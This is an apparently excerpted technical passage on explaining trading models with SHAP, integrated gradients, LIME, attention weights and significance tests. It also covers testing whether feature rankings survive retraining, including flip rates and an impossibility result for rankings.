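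Dividing the error can also help a firm monitor a live model. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms in a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. The swap was not apparent in the model's total error, but it visibly changed the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms. They also found a real, temporary fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed. A trading firm could watch for a broken data feed in the same way, although price noise would make small faults harder to see.

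### When a decisive feature scores zero

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of zero and give credit to an irrelevant one. The paper defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

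Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a small example with two yes/no features. With trading labels, the model's forecasts in basis points are:

| | Trend up | Trend down |
|---|---|---|
| **A high** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **A low** | 1.5 | −0.5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, so the average forecast is 0.75. When A is high and the trend is up, the forecast is 1.0, and the Shapley values are 0 for A and 0.25 for the trend. Yet the trend has no effect on the forecast while A is high, and if A had been low with the trend still up, the forecast would have been 1.5.

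A scores zero because two effects cancel. Learning A first raises the expected forecast from 0.75 to 1.0, but learning it after the trend lowers the expected forecast from 1.25 to 1.0. A feature can therefore influence a forecast and still score zero, so an investigator should not rule out a feature because of a zero score.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that misleading cases exist for any number of features above two or three. Their proof covers models with yes/no inputs and outputs, and assumes all combinations of inputs are equally likely. Létoffé and colleagues describe further examples with continuous models. These results show that misleading cases are possible in many kinds of model, but not how often they occur in a trained trading model.

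They also discuss the common defence that SHAP has a record in leading journals and tens of thousands of citations, and reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. A stronger defence is that SHAP serves a different purpose. It divides the gap between this forecast and the average one among the inputs, and a rising trend does make an above-average forecast more likely when A is unknown.

The critics do not reject Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the fault to the value function, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes replacements for it. The replacement that Létoffé and colleagues use sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. With this value function, A scores 1 in the example and the trend scores 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies explanations of database queries, also suggests alternatives that might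 overcome SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

For a trading algorithm, the corrected score depends on whether the firm explains the forecast or the order. Suppose the algorithm buys whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 basis points. A high value of A guarantees a purchase, and so does a rising trend, which makes the forecast either 1.0 or 1.5. Each feature therefore scores one half for the order, although A alone guarantees the forecast. An investigator who asks why the firm bought would want the scores for the order.

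Létoffé and colleagues compared their software, nuSHAP, with SHAP on standard data sets, none of them from markets. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical top rankings, the average similarity for boosted trees was between 0.05 and 0.43. The definitions therefore differ in practice as well as in theory, but the comparison does not show which ranking is more useful, because nuSHAP uses the critics' own definition of relevance. Short lists of features that guarantee a forecast may also be rare when a model has hundreds of continuous features.

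### SHAP in a cryptocurrency trading model

These issues arise in the CatBoost study by Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk, which covers five cryptocurrencies ranked 1st (Bitcoin), 20th, 40th, 60th and 100th by market value at the start of 2022. They trained each model on a rolling window of data from the Binance futures exchange, left a gap, and tested it on a later period. They calculated SHAP values on the test data with TreeSHAP.

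The study also examined how each feature's contribution varied with the feature's value. More buying pressure raised the forecast, but by less and less at the extremes, and this pattern was similar across the cryptocurrencies. Order-book imbalance also contributed more where the minimum price step was large relative to the price, which fits the theory that imbalance is then more informative about the next price change.

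The study describes the resulting rankings as "trustworthy", partly because SHAP accounts for interactions and correlations between features. The claim about correlations is weak, because path-dependent TreeSHAP handles them imperfectly and the interventional version ignores them by design when it fills in missing features. The study does not state which version it used. Its correlation chart shows a negative correlation between imbalance and the distance of trade prices from the mid-price, so the choice could affect how SHAP divides importance between these two leading families of features.

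The agreement between the rankings for the five cryptocurrencies is better evidence, but still limited. All five models were of the same type and used the same exchange and feature list, so any bias in the importance measure would probably recur in each of them. The check with a different training objective is also weaker than it sounds. According to the study's description of its method, the models were trained on squared error, and the direction-based objective was used only to choose among them.

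Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk do not report a comparison with another importance measure, a random-column benchmark, or a test of what happens when the leading features are removed. They also do not report how much the ranking changes when the same model is retrained with different random seeds. Their results support the claim that a few broad kinds of order-book information matter in all five markets, but are not enough to establish the exact order of the features.

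The simulated trading results also show that explaining a forecast may reveal little about how an algorithm behaves. Two strategies used the same forecasts, so a SHAP report on the forecasts would have been identical for both. One bought and sold immediately at the available prices, while the other placed limit orders and waited. The immediate strategy significantly outperformed buying and holding for three of the five cryptocurrencies, though the simulation ignored trading delays. The waiting strategy did not significantly outperform buying and holding for any of them. During the crash of 10 October 2025, the immediate strategy made a large profit by selling Bitcoin short for about 20 seconds, while the waiting strategy kept buying as the price fell and lost thousands of simulated dollars.

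## Importance measures for neural networks

Permutation importance and SHAP need only a model's inputs and forecasts, so a firm can apply both unchanged to a neural network. Unlike a tree ensemble's forecast, a network's forecast usually changes gradually as a feature changes, so software can calculate how steeply it rises or falls. Some networks also compute internal weights that resemble importance scores. Measures that use these slopes or weights are fast, but several have failed basic tests.

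### Replacing a feature with a fixed value

One common measure uses only the network's forecasts. A program sets one feature to zero at every time step, runs the trained network on the altered data, and records how much accuracy falls. This takes one run per feature and needs no random shuffling. In a linear model, zeroing a standardised feature with weight *b* raises the squared error by *b*², half as much as shuffling does.

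Gu, Kelly and Xiu used this measure in their 2020 study of monthly returns on almost 30,000 US stocks between 1957 and 2016. They compared linear methods, tree ensembles and neural networks, using 94 company characteristics and eight macroeconomic variables. The best model, a network with three hidden layers (the layers between input and output), explained only 0.40% of the variation in returns in later data. They replaced each characteristic with the company's rank among all stocks that month, scaled from −1 to 1, so zero represented the middle of the ranking.

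The most important characteristics were largely the same across models. Recent price trends ranked highest, along with measures of liquidity, risk and valuation. Gu, Kelly and Xiu added five artificial characteristics unrelated to returns, and these ranked near the bottom. However, the researchers measured importance on the training data, so the scores partly reflect how the models fit noise.

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) turns the same operation into a statistical test that works for any model. The test replaces a feature with a reference value, such as its average in the training data, and calculates the change in error for each observation in the test set. If the error rises significantly more often than it falls, the feature is significant. The test gives exact p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature were useless) and needs no retraining.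 The paper applies it to credit scoring and mortgage behaviour.

Price data are harder to test because the signal is weak. In a linear model, replacing a feature that explains 1% of the variation in price moves would raise the error at only about 51.6% of test moments. The firm would need about 4,000 independent observations for that share to be two standard errors above 50%. The test also ignores how much each error changes, which keeps a few extreme price moves from dominating the result but can cause the test to miss rare effects. If a volatility measure affects forecasts only in the most turbulent 1% of moments, replacing it leaves most errors unchanged, and the test will not find it significant.

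### Squared sensitivities and significance tests

A *sensitivity* is the change in the forecast per unit of change in a feature, for a very small change. Mathematically, it is a partial derivative, or gradient. Training already relies on similar derivatives, so standard software calculates it quickly. It differs from one moment to the next, and a global score averages its square:

score = average of (∂forecast / ∂feature)²

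Squaring keeps positive and negative sensitivities from cancelling. In a linear model, the score is *b*² again. Measuring a price change in pounds rather than pence multiplies its score by 10,000, so a firm should standardise all features before comparing them.

Gu, Kelly and Xiu used squared sensitivities as a second importance measure for their networks. The two sets of scores had correlations of at least 84%, so the choice of measure had little effect on the ranking. However, both measures used the training data.

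Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, asked how large a score has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If a feature has no effect on the outcome, its true score is zero, but a network fitted to noisy data will give it a slightly positive one. They worked out how these chance scores behave in large samples and approximated them by simulation:

1. Create 500 networks with random weights.
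2. Draw a random number for each network, with a typical size that depends on the size of the network's outputs. Select the network with the highest number.
3. Record the selected network's average squared sensitivity to the feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. The feature is significant at the 5% level if its actual score, after rescaling, exceeds 95% of the recorded scores.

Horel and Giesecke tried the test on simulated data with eight features, seven of which affected the outcome, mostly in nonlinear ways. In all 250 data sets, the test found those seven and never flagged the useless one. A linear regression reliably found only the feature with a linear effect. But when Horel and Giesecke used a different method to approximate the scores expected by chance, the test flagged the useless feature in 35% of the data sets instead of the intended 5%.

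The test also performed well when some features were correlated, with false alarms in only 0.4% of data sets. However, the useless feature was independent of the others, so the experiment did not cover the harder case of a useless feature that nearly duplicates a useful one. The simulated outcomes also contained almost no noise, unlike price moves.

In an application to 76,247 house sales in California, 64 of 68 features were significant at the 5% level. The top feature's score was about 29 times that of the tenth-ranked feature. With that much data, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so a report should show the size of each score beside its p-value.

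Horel and Giesecke's proof covers networks with a single hidden layer. In *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks* (2020), Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin extended it to several layers, provided that the units use a smooth function, which excludes the common function that replaces negative values with zero. They applied the test to US stocks from 1967 to 2019 and found that only a few of 78 characteristics were significant at the 1% level in all five networks. The previous month's return had the highest score, followed by measures of trading volume and its variability.

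Fallahgoul and colleagues found that none of the eight macroeconomic variables was significant. Gu, Kelly and Xiu, by contrast, had described the stock market's overall book-to-market ratio as a critical predictor in all their models. But they rescaled the eight variables' scores to sum to 1, so the scores can't show whether the variables matter as a group. *Deep Learning for Conditional Asset Pricing Models* (2025) reports that changing most macroeconomic variables affected its return predictions more than changing company characteristics did. Its network handles the two kinds of input separately and multiplies the results, so its disagreement with Fallahgoul and colleagues may come from the design of the networks.

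There are also reasons to doubt the p-values. In simulations designed to resemble stock returns, Fallahgoul and colleagues' test at the 5% level flagged 12% to 20% of the features outside the true model as significant. Their theory does not explicitly account for dependence over time, which is strong in order-book data with overlapping windows. Their networks explained 9.9% to 12.2% of the variation in monthly returns, far above Gu, Kelly and Xiu's 0.40%. A validator seeing this gap would want to rule out leaked information before interpreting any ranking.

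### Saturated units and integrated gradients

A sensitivity describes the network only near the current input. Suppose a forecast equals A, the one-second imbalance in standardised units, when A is at most 1, and equals 1 when A is higher. If A is 2, a small change in A does not affect the forecast, so the sensitivity is zero, even though lowering A to 0 would reduce the forecast from 1 to 0.

Engineers call such a flat region *saturation*. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes how saturation can give important features zero attribution. This could easily happen in trading models. In the cryptocurrency study by Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk, the effect of buying pressure levelled off at the extremes, so the sensitivity could be lowest when the imbalance was strongest.

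*Integrated gradients* addresses this problem by adding up sensitivities over a wider range. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference input, also called a baseline, and move in a straight line to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

- F is the network's forecast, x the actual input and x′ the reference input.
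- α is the position along the line, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input.
- The integral is the average sensitivity to feature *i* along the line.

In the saturation example, with a reference of 0, the sensitivity is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average sensitivity is 0.5 and A has moved by 2, so A receives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the entire forecast. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), the method's inventors found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of it.

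The attributions from integrated gradients sum to the actual forecast minus the forecast at the reference, a property called completeness. Shapley values also have a fixed sum. Two networks that make the same forecast for every input receive the same attributions. In a linear model, the attribution is *b* × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which equals the Shapley value under independent replacement if the reference is the background average.

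Integrated gradients was originally claimed to be the only method of its kind to satisfy such properties. Later work found counterexamples, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, which gives four other sets of conditions that do single it out within a class of methods. Completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the forecast, is also poor evidence in a validation report that an explanation is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to satisfy completeness pass a check for it trivially.

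### Choosing a neutral market

The choice of reference can change the explanation completely. Suppose the forecast is A multiplied by the price trend. If A is 2 and the trend is 1, the forecast is 2.

| Reference input | Forecast at the reference | Attribution to A | Attribution to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, trend = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 0, trend = 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A = 1, trend = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

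In the first row, the sensitivity to A equals the trend, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in A gives an attribution of 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note that most networks have a possible reference with a forecast near zero. All three references in the table give a forecast of exactly zero, so we cannot choose between them on that basis.

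A black picture is a common reference for images, but markets have no obvious equivalent. An imbalance of zero is easy to interpret, since it means equal buying and selling interest. A volatility of zero would mean that the price never moves, so a recent average is more realistic. A zero return is ordinary over one second but not necessarily over a month, since a share that returns zero while the market falls by 10% has done exceptionally well. Ranking each share against the others, as Gu, Kelly and Xiu did, avoids this problem.

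The choice is harder for a network that takes the order book directly as input. *DeepLOB* (2018) describes one that uses the last 100 updates of the book, each with prices and volumes for ten levels on both sides, or 4,000 numbers in total. With raw numbers, an input of zeros would describe an empty book with prices of zero. If the firm standardises the numbers first, zeros mean average prices and volumes, but the average price may be far from the current one.

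A firm could instead keep the current prices and set the volumes on both sides of each level to their average. Comparing this balanced book with the actual one isolates the effect of imbalance. But the bid-ask spread and the price level receive no credit, because they are the same in both books. As with SHAP's background period, the firm should choose the reference before an incident and check whether the leading features change under a reasonable alternative.

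The straight line to the actual input can also pass through impossible states. If the product of A and the trend has its own column, then halfway along the line for the first row, that column is 1 while A times the trend is only 0.5.

### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one forecast without access to the network's gradients. It creates many altered copies of the current input and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, to the network's forecasts, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The regression's coefficients serve as the explanation.

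The result depends on how far the copies spread from the original. In the saturation example, the forecast equals A up to 1 and stays flat above it, and A is currently 2. Suppose the program draws values of A evenly from a range around 2 and weights them equally:

| Range of A in the copies | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.16 |
| −2 to 6 | 0.32 |

All three slopes are correct for the ranges they cover. The slope over the narrowest range shows how the network would respond to a small change in A, while the slope over the widest summarises its behaviour across most of the market's normal range. A LIME chart is therefore ambiguous if it doesn't state the width. LIME also alters the copies at random, so the results can differ between runs. Altering parts of an order book separately can also produce books that could not exist.

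*DeepLOB* used LIME to compare its network with an earlier one on the same order-book input. For each example, LIME marked the ten areas that most supported the predicted price direction and the ten that most opposed it. Most of the input had little influence on the earlier network. The paper plausibly attributes this to that network's large filters and to layers that keep only the highest value in each neighbourhood. But using more of the input does not necessarily make a network better. The evidence that DeepLOB was better comes from its predictions, which scored 83% on a combined measure of precision and recall on one public benchmark, compared with 55% for the earlier network.

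### Attention and variable-selection weights

Some networks produce, along with each forecast, weights that look like explanations. An *attention* layer gives past moments weights that sum to 1 and passes on the weighted average of numerical summaries of those moments. A *variable-selection* layer weights features in a similar way. The momentum transformer, a futures-trading network that Wood, Giegerich, Roberts and Zohren presented in 2021, contains both. It outputs a trading position, so its weights relate more directly to the trading decision than an explanation of a price forecast would.

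A high attention weight need not mean a large contribution. Suppose one past moment has a weight of 0.9 and a summary value of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The first adds 0.09 to the average and the second adds 0.5, so the moment with the lower weight contributes more. In a network with several layers, the summary of one moment may also contain information from others, which makes it hard to trace a weight back to an original input.

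In 2019, researchers on language models disagreed about whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. Jain and Wallace showed that they could often replace the weights with very different ones while barely changing the prediction, and concluded that attention is not an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that weights altered for a single prediction do not amount to a different trained model, and that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. For a supervisor who wants to know why a particular algorithm sent an order, whether alternative weights exist matters less than whether the moments given high attention influenced the output.

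Newer tests suggest that how well attention explains a network's behaviour depends on the network. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (2026) tested explanations of networks that recommend products or videos from a user's past choices. On its scale, scores near −1 indicate an explanation that matches the network's behaviour, and positive scores indicate a misleading one. Attention scored +0.93 for a basic transformer on one data set. For another transformer, it scored −0.75 on the same data and −0.94 on film ratings. Integrated gradients scored below −0.9 in every test on the two most reliable networks. A trading firm should not assume that attention explains its own network well just because it did so for a similar one.

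Attention weights over time also cannot show which feature mattered. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), which predicts the remaining life of engines from sensor readings, copies each moment's attention weight to all the sensors, so every sensor has the same weight at that moment. In a trading model, these weights could direct an investigator to 23:27 but not show whether imbalance or volatility mattered then.

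### Tests that exposed failures

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising the weights, all together or layer by layer, and comparing the new explanations with the originals. In a second test, they train a network on shuffled outcomes and compare its explanations with those of the real network. If the explanations barely change, they cannot describe what the real network learned.

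*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two methods for image networks, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, that failed because their results did not depend on the weights. Both alter the gradients on their way back through the network. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the results of methods that leave the gradients unmodified did change when the weights were randomized.

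However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the right answer, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. A method that passes can also still rank features wrongly, because the test only checks whether its explanations respond to the network's weights. Even so, a trading firm can easily run the test. If imbalance ranks highest for a network with random weights, its rank may come from how the firm scaled or arranged the inputs.

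Time series add another difficulty, because an explanation has to identify both the right moment and the right feature. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested many explanation methods on recurrent networks (which process a series one step at a time), convolutional networks and transformers, using artificial series in which the locations of the informative values were known. In general, the combinations of method and network failed to identify important features over time reliably, mainly because they confused the time and feature dimensions. For example, an explanation might mark the right moment but spread importance over features that did not matter then.

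Their remedy scores each moment first and then the features within it, which improved the results substantially. A firm could build a similar test by inserting a known pattern into artificial order-book data and training a copy of its network to detect that pattern. *xaitimesynth* (2026) provides software for such tests.

### Recent results on time series and order books

By 2026, the better methods clearly outperform chance, but their quality still varies. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found that, on average over 30 sales series, removing the inputs an explanation had ranked highest worsened forecasts much faster than removing inputs at random. But the gap varied so much between series that its standard deviation was about as large as its mean. For a firm that trades hundreds of shares, a good average result would therefore not guarantee a good explanation for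 any one of them.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a list with one score per input cannot represent how an earlier value can affect the output through later ones. If a burst of buying raises the imbalance, which then moves the price trend, a list can show that all three inputs are important but not how they are linked. The paper argues that a faithful global explanation should be a graph of dependencies.

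Studies of order-book networks tend to find that familiar features matter. *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025) predicts whether a waiting order will be filled. It used a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, and volume imbalance scored high at every horizon examined, as it had in an earlier network. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) also checked its explanation against market data. It used Shapley values to plot how forecasts depended on past returns and trades, then compared these curves with the same relationships measured directly in the data and found close agreement. This is good evidence that the network learned a real pattern, but weaker evidence that the method correctly divides any single forecast among its inputs.

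Feature-importance measures are limited for networks that have no hand-built features. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) studied a network that generates realistic order flow. They trained it on four years of order messages for eight large US stocks, without giving it the order book. Imbalance was not an input, so an importance chart could not rank it. Instead, they fitted a regression to predict market quantities, including imbalance, from the network's internal state.

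The main quantity of interest was order-flow imbalance, the net buying pressure over the last 500 messages. The regression explained 59% of its variation in a month outside the network's training data, compared with 1% for an identical network with random weights. For the bid-ask spread, the regression explained 83% of the variation with the trained network and 43% with the random one, so much of that information was available without any training.

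A network may encode a quantity without using it. To test this, Mohl and colleagues pushed the network's internal state in the direction associated with buying pressure. The predicted probability that the next message would be a buy rose steadily with the size of the push, compared with pushes in control directions. This is stronger evidence of use than an attribution score, because they changed the internal state and observed the effect. But the result concerns predictions of the next message, not profitable price forecasts. A simple regression on the internal state explained only about 4% of the variation in the price move over the next 25 messages, no more than a regression on the visible order book.

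## Testing whether a ranking survives retraining

Each score described so far applies to one trained model. When a retrained model ranks the features differently, a reviewer has to find out why.

A ranking can change for three reasons, and each has its own test:

| Cause | Test | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the explanation method | Recalculate the scores several times | The model and the test data |
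| Another model that predicts equally well | Retrain with new random seeds or resampled training rows | The training period and the test data |
| A change in the market | Retrain on later periods | The type of model and its settings |

Each test also picks up the randomness of the ones above it, so the firm should run them in this order.

The usual measure is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs of retrained models in which two features swap places. If A ranks above B in 16 of 25 models and below it in the other nine, then 16 × 9 = 144 of the 300 pairs of models order the two features differently, and the flip rate is 48%. Two features in random order have a flip rate of about 50%, which is practically the maximum.

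### Recalculating the scores on a fixed model

Unlike permutation importance, LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP, TreeSHAP gives the same answer every time if the background sample and the explained forecasts stay the same.

Man and Chan tested permutation importance, LIME and SHAP on artificial data, public data sets and the trades of a live investment strategy, and found permutation importance the least stable. For the top-ranked features, LIME was at least as stable as SHAP. The three methods did not necessarily select the same features, even after many repeats. Keeping only the selected features improved predictions on new data by about the same amount with all three methods, so the more stable methods did not find noticeably better predictors.

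In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) compared this kind of noise with the effect of retraining. They used a medical data set with 30 measurements of breast tumours, which form 435 pairs of features, and called a pair unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10%. When they explained a single neural network 20 times with a sampling version of SHAP, drawing a new background sample each time, 11% of the pairs were unstable with samples of 50 observations and 4% with samples of 200. When they explained 20 separately trained networks instead, 87% were unstable. A larger background sample would have removed only a small part of the problem.

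The two tests are easy to confuse, as a study of card fraud shows. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) ranked features by SHAP on 30 random samples of 200 test transactions. They measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A boosted model scored 0.99 and an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, scored 0.50. They call the boosted model's explanations suitable for documentation under SR 11-7, the predecessor of SR 26-2, but they describe no retraining for this test. Their scores measure how much a ranking depends on which transactions the firm explains, so a ranking that passes could still change completely when the model is retrained.

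Simulations by Caraker and colleagues support this. When the correlation between features was 0.9, the flip rate for single models was 18.7%. Resampling the data used to explain each model left the rate almost unchanged at 18.8%, while averaging the scores of 25 separately trained models reduced it to 3.7%.

### Models that predict equally well

The *Rashomon set* is the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Formally, the set contains every model whose expected loss is within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable loss.

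If the firm tolerates a loss of 0.3 percentage points, this set includes both the A + B model, which explained 10% of the variation in price moves, and the 2A model, which explained 9.7%. By symmetry, it also includes a model that forecasts 2B.

More data narrows the set, but slowly when features are near-duplicates. In a linear regression on two standardised features with correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated difference between their weights is

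2σ² / [n(1 − ρ)]

where σ² is the variance of the errors and n the number of independent observations. At a correlation of 0.95, this is 20 times as large as for uncorrelated features. Suppose the true weights of A and B are 1.1 and 0.9, and the error variance is 35.1, as in the permutation example. The firm then needs about 140,000 observations before the difference of 0.2 is two standard errors. That is six US trading days of non-overlapping one-second forecasts, slightly more than the five days on which Aït-Sahalia and colleagues refitted their model. If the true weights are equal, no amount of data will settle the order.

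A firm can test whether a ranking survives retraining by changing the random seed, but only if the training program uses randomness. Caraker and colleagues point out that XGBoost gives identical rankings for every seed if it samples neither rows nor features. A firm with those settings could truthfully report perfect stability across 50 seeds without learning whether the ranking is robust. Resampling the training rows avoids this problem. For order-book data, the firm should resample whole days, because neighbouring rows overlap in time.

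### How boosting favours the feature it splits on first

Suppose features A and B are equally informative, and the first tree in a boosted model splits on A because of a small chance difference in the training data. Later trees fit the remaining errors. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, both features are now less useful, but A keeps a slight advantage because the remaining errors still follow its values a little more closely. This advantage accumulates over many trees. Letting each tree use only a random subset of the features weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

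The paper tested this on a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the top feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily as the number of trees grew. When the same total number of trees was spread over independent models and their scores averaged, the share stayed flat. A larger single model can therefore make the ranking less reliable. On a stability scale with a maximum of 1, a model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, an ordinary tuned model 0.958 and the averages about 0.978. The gap was much wider on the tumour data, where the tuned model scored 0.376 and the average 0.925.

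Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for how unequal the two features' scores become:

importance of A / importance of B = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Once the model has used feature A, only a share 1 − ρ² of feature B's variance is new information, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.95, that share is 0.0975. If splits were divided in proportion to new information, A would get about 10 times as many as B, or about 91 of every 100 splits on the pair to B's 9.

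The formula assumes that the features are normally distributed, that each tree extracts all the useful information from the feature it splits on, and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. Real trees fall well short of the second assumption because a single split captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. This lowers the predicted ratio to about 2.4. Caraker and colleagues counted the splits in trained models at a correlation of 0.95 and found ratios from 1.3 for trees three levels deep to 2.6 for trees ten levels deep. The deepest trees already had a ratio of 2.2 at a correlation of only 0.3, so correlation was not the main reason for their imbalance. A validator should not expect a tenfold difference, but even a small one is enough to decide which feature ranks first.

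Random forests should be affected less, because each tree is trained independently. In theory the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, though Caraker and colleagues did not test this. By contrast, the lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, which makes the ratio infinite.

### Why a ranking cannot have every desirable property

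Caraker and colleagues define three properties that a reader might want from a ranking:

- It is *faithful* if it places A above B whenever the model gives A the higher score.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every equally good model.
- It is *complete* if it places one feature of every pair above the other. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

Now suppose that one good model gives A the higher score and another gives B the higher score. No ranking can then have all three properties:

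1. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. Say it places A above B.
2. If the ranking is stable, it also places A above B for the second model.
3. The second model gives B the higher score, so a faithful ranking must place B above A.
4. The ranking cannot do both. Starting with B above A leads to the same contradiction with the first model.

The proof works for any importance measure and any type of model, and Caraker and colleagues verified it with Lean, a proof-checking program. But it nearly restates its premise, since a fixed ranking cannot match two models that rank features differently. How much it matters in practice depends on how often equally good models do so.

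A firm can respond by giving up one of the properties. If it gives up stability, it reports the ranking for the model that made the trade and makes no claim about other models. This is the right choice for explaining an order. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with 10,000 loan applications, 43% of the rejected applicants received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. A trading firm that explained last month's order with this month's model could likewise report the wrong main reason.

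If the firm gives up completeness, it can declare A and B tied, or rank the imbalance features as one group. Clustered permutation gave almost the same group score for the A + B and 2A models, so the group's rank can survive a retraining that reverses the order of the features within it. The firm could also report that A ranks above B in 16 of 25 models. The proof does not apply to this figure because it is a frequency rather than a ranking.

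### How often rankings flip

In their main simulation, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on 20 features in four groups of five. With a correlation of 0.9 within each group, features from the same group swapped places in 48% of model pairs, and features from different groups in under 2%. This is good evidence for reporting groups of features. The 48% is not a general rate, though, since their simulation with ten features, described above, gave 18.7% at the same correlation.

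Another of their experiments is closer to trading because its features were moving averages and similar transformations of five artificial time series. Of 30 pairs of features from the same series, eight had a flip rate above 10%. The worst pair, a series and its five-step average, had a correlation of 0.996 and a flip rate of 51%, which is about the maximum possible with 50 models. A and B are also a same-series pair, because both average the same imbalance. But features from different series flipped slightly more often on average, so similar importance can cause flips without high correlation.

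On real data, the results vary widely:

| Data | Models | Importance measure | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Boosted trees | TreeSHAP | 41% |
| Breast tumours | Boosted trees | Permutation importance | 91% |
| Breast tumours | Neural networks | Sampling version of SHAP | 87% |
| Lending Club loans | Boosted trees | TreeSHAP | None of the three correlated pairs |

The tumour figures overstate the effect of retraining, because each model used a different split of the data into training and test sets. In a related run with boosted trees, 37% of pairs were unstable when the split changed and 23% when it stayed the same. Keeping the same split also fixed the training rows, so the difference does not come entirely from the test sets. Some of the instability in permutation importance probably comes from the shuffling itself. The data set also has only 569 tumours, and the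 models of a trading firm with millions of observations should vary less.

Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In the Lending Club data, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so their order never came close to changing. In the tumour data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and almost equal importance, and they swapped places in 48% of model pairs. A trading firm's many versions of imbalance are more likely to resemble the tumour measurements.

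A high overall agreement score can hide large changes in the ranks of individual features. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models predicted defaults about equally well, and their SHAP rankings agreed closely overall (Kendall's W = 0.9775). The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. The least important features also kept steady ranks, but the ranks of those in the middle varied widely. One indicator of repayment status in August 2005 took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79.

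Kendall's W stays high because it mostly reflects the large distances between the top and bottom of the list. If the 79 features formed 39 neighbouring pairs, and every pair swapped places at random with each retraining, W would still be above 0.999. Lin and Wang's significance test is no stricter, since it only rules out completely random rankings. A firm should therefore report flip rates for the features that matter to its explanation, even if overall agreement is excellent.

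### Separating market changes from retraining noise

To test whether a ranking survives a change in the market, the firm has to train the model on different periods, which should not overlap. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues' models for two consecutive days share four of their five training days, so a firm that retrains daily on a five-day window should compare versions at least five trading days apart.

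Suppose A's importance score is higher than the price trend's by an average of 0.10 across 25 models trained on March data, and lower by an average of 0.14 across 25 models trained on June data. In both months the gap has a standard deviation of 0.20 across models. If the models within each month differ only in their seeds, the standard error of each average is 0.20/√25, or 0.04, and that of the change between months is about 0.057. The change of 0.24 is more than four times as large, so randomness in training cannot plausibly explain it.

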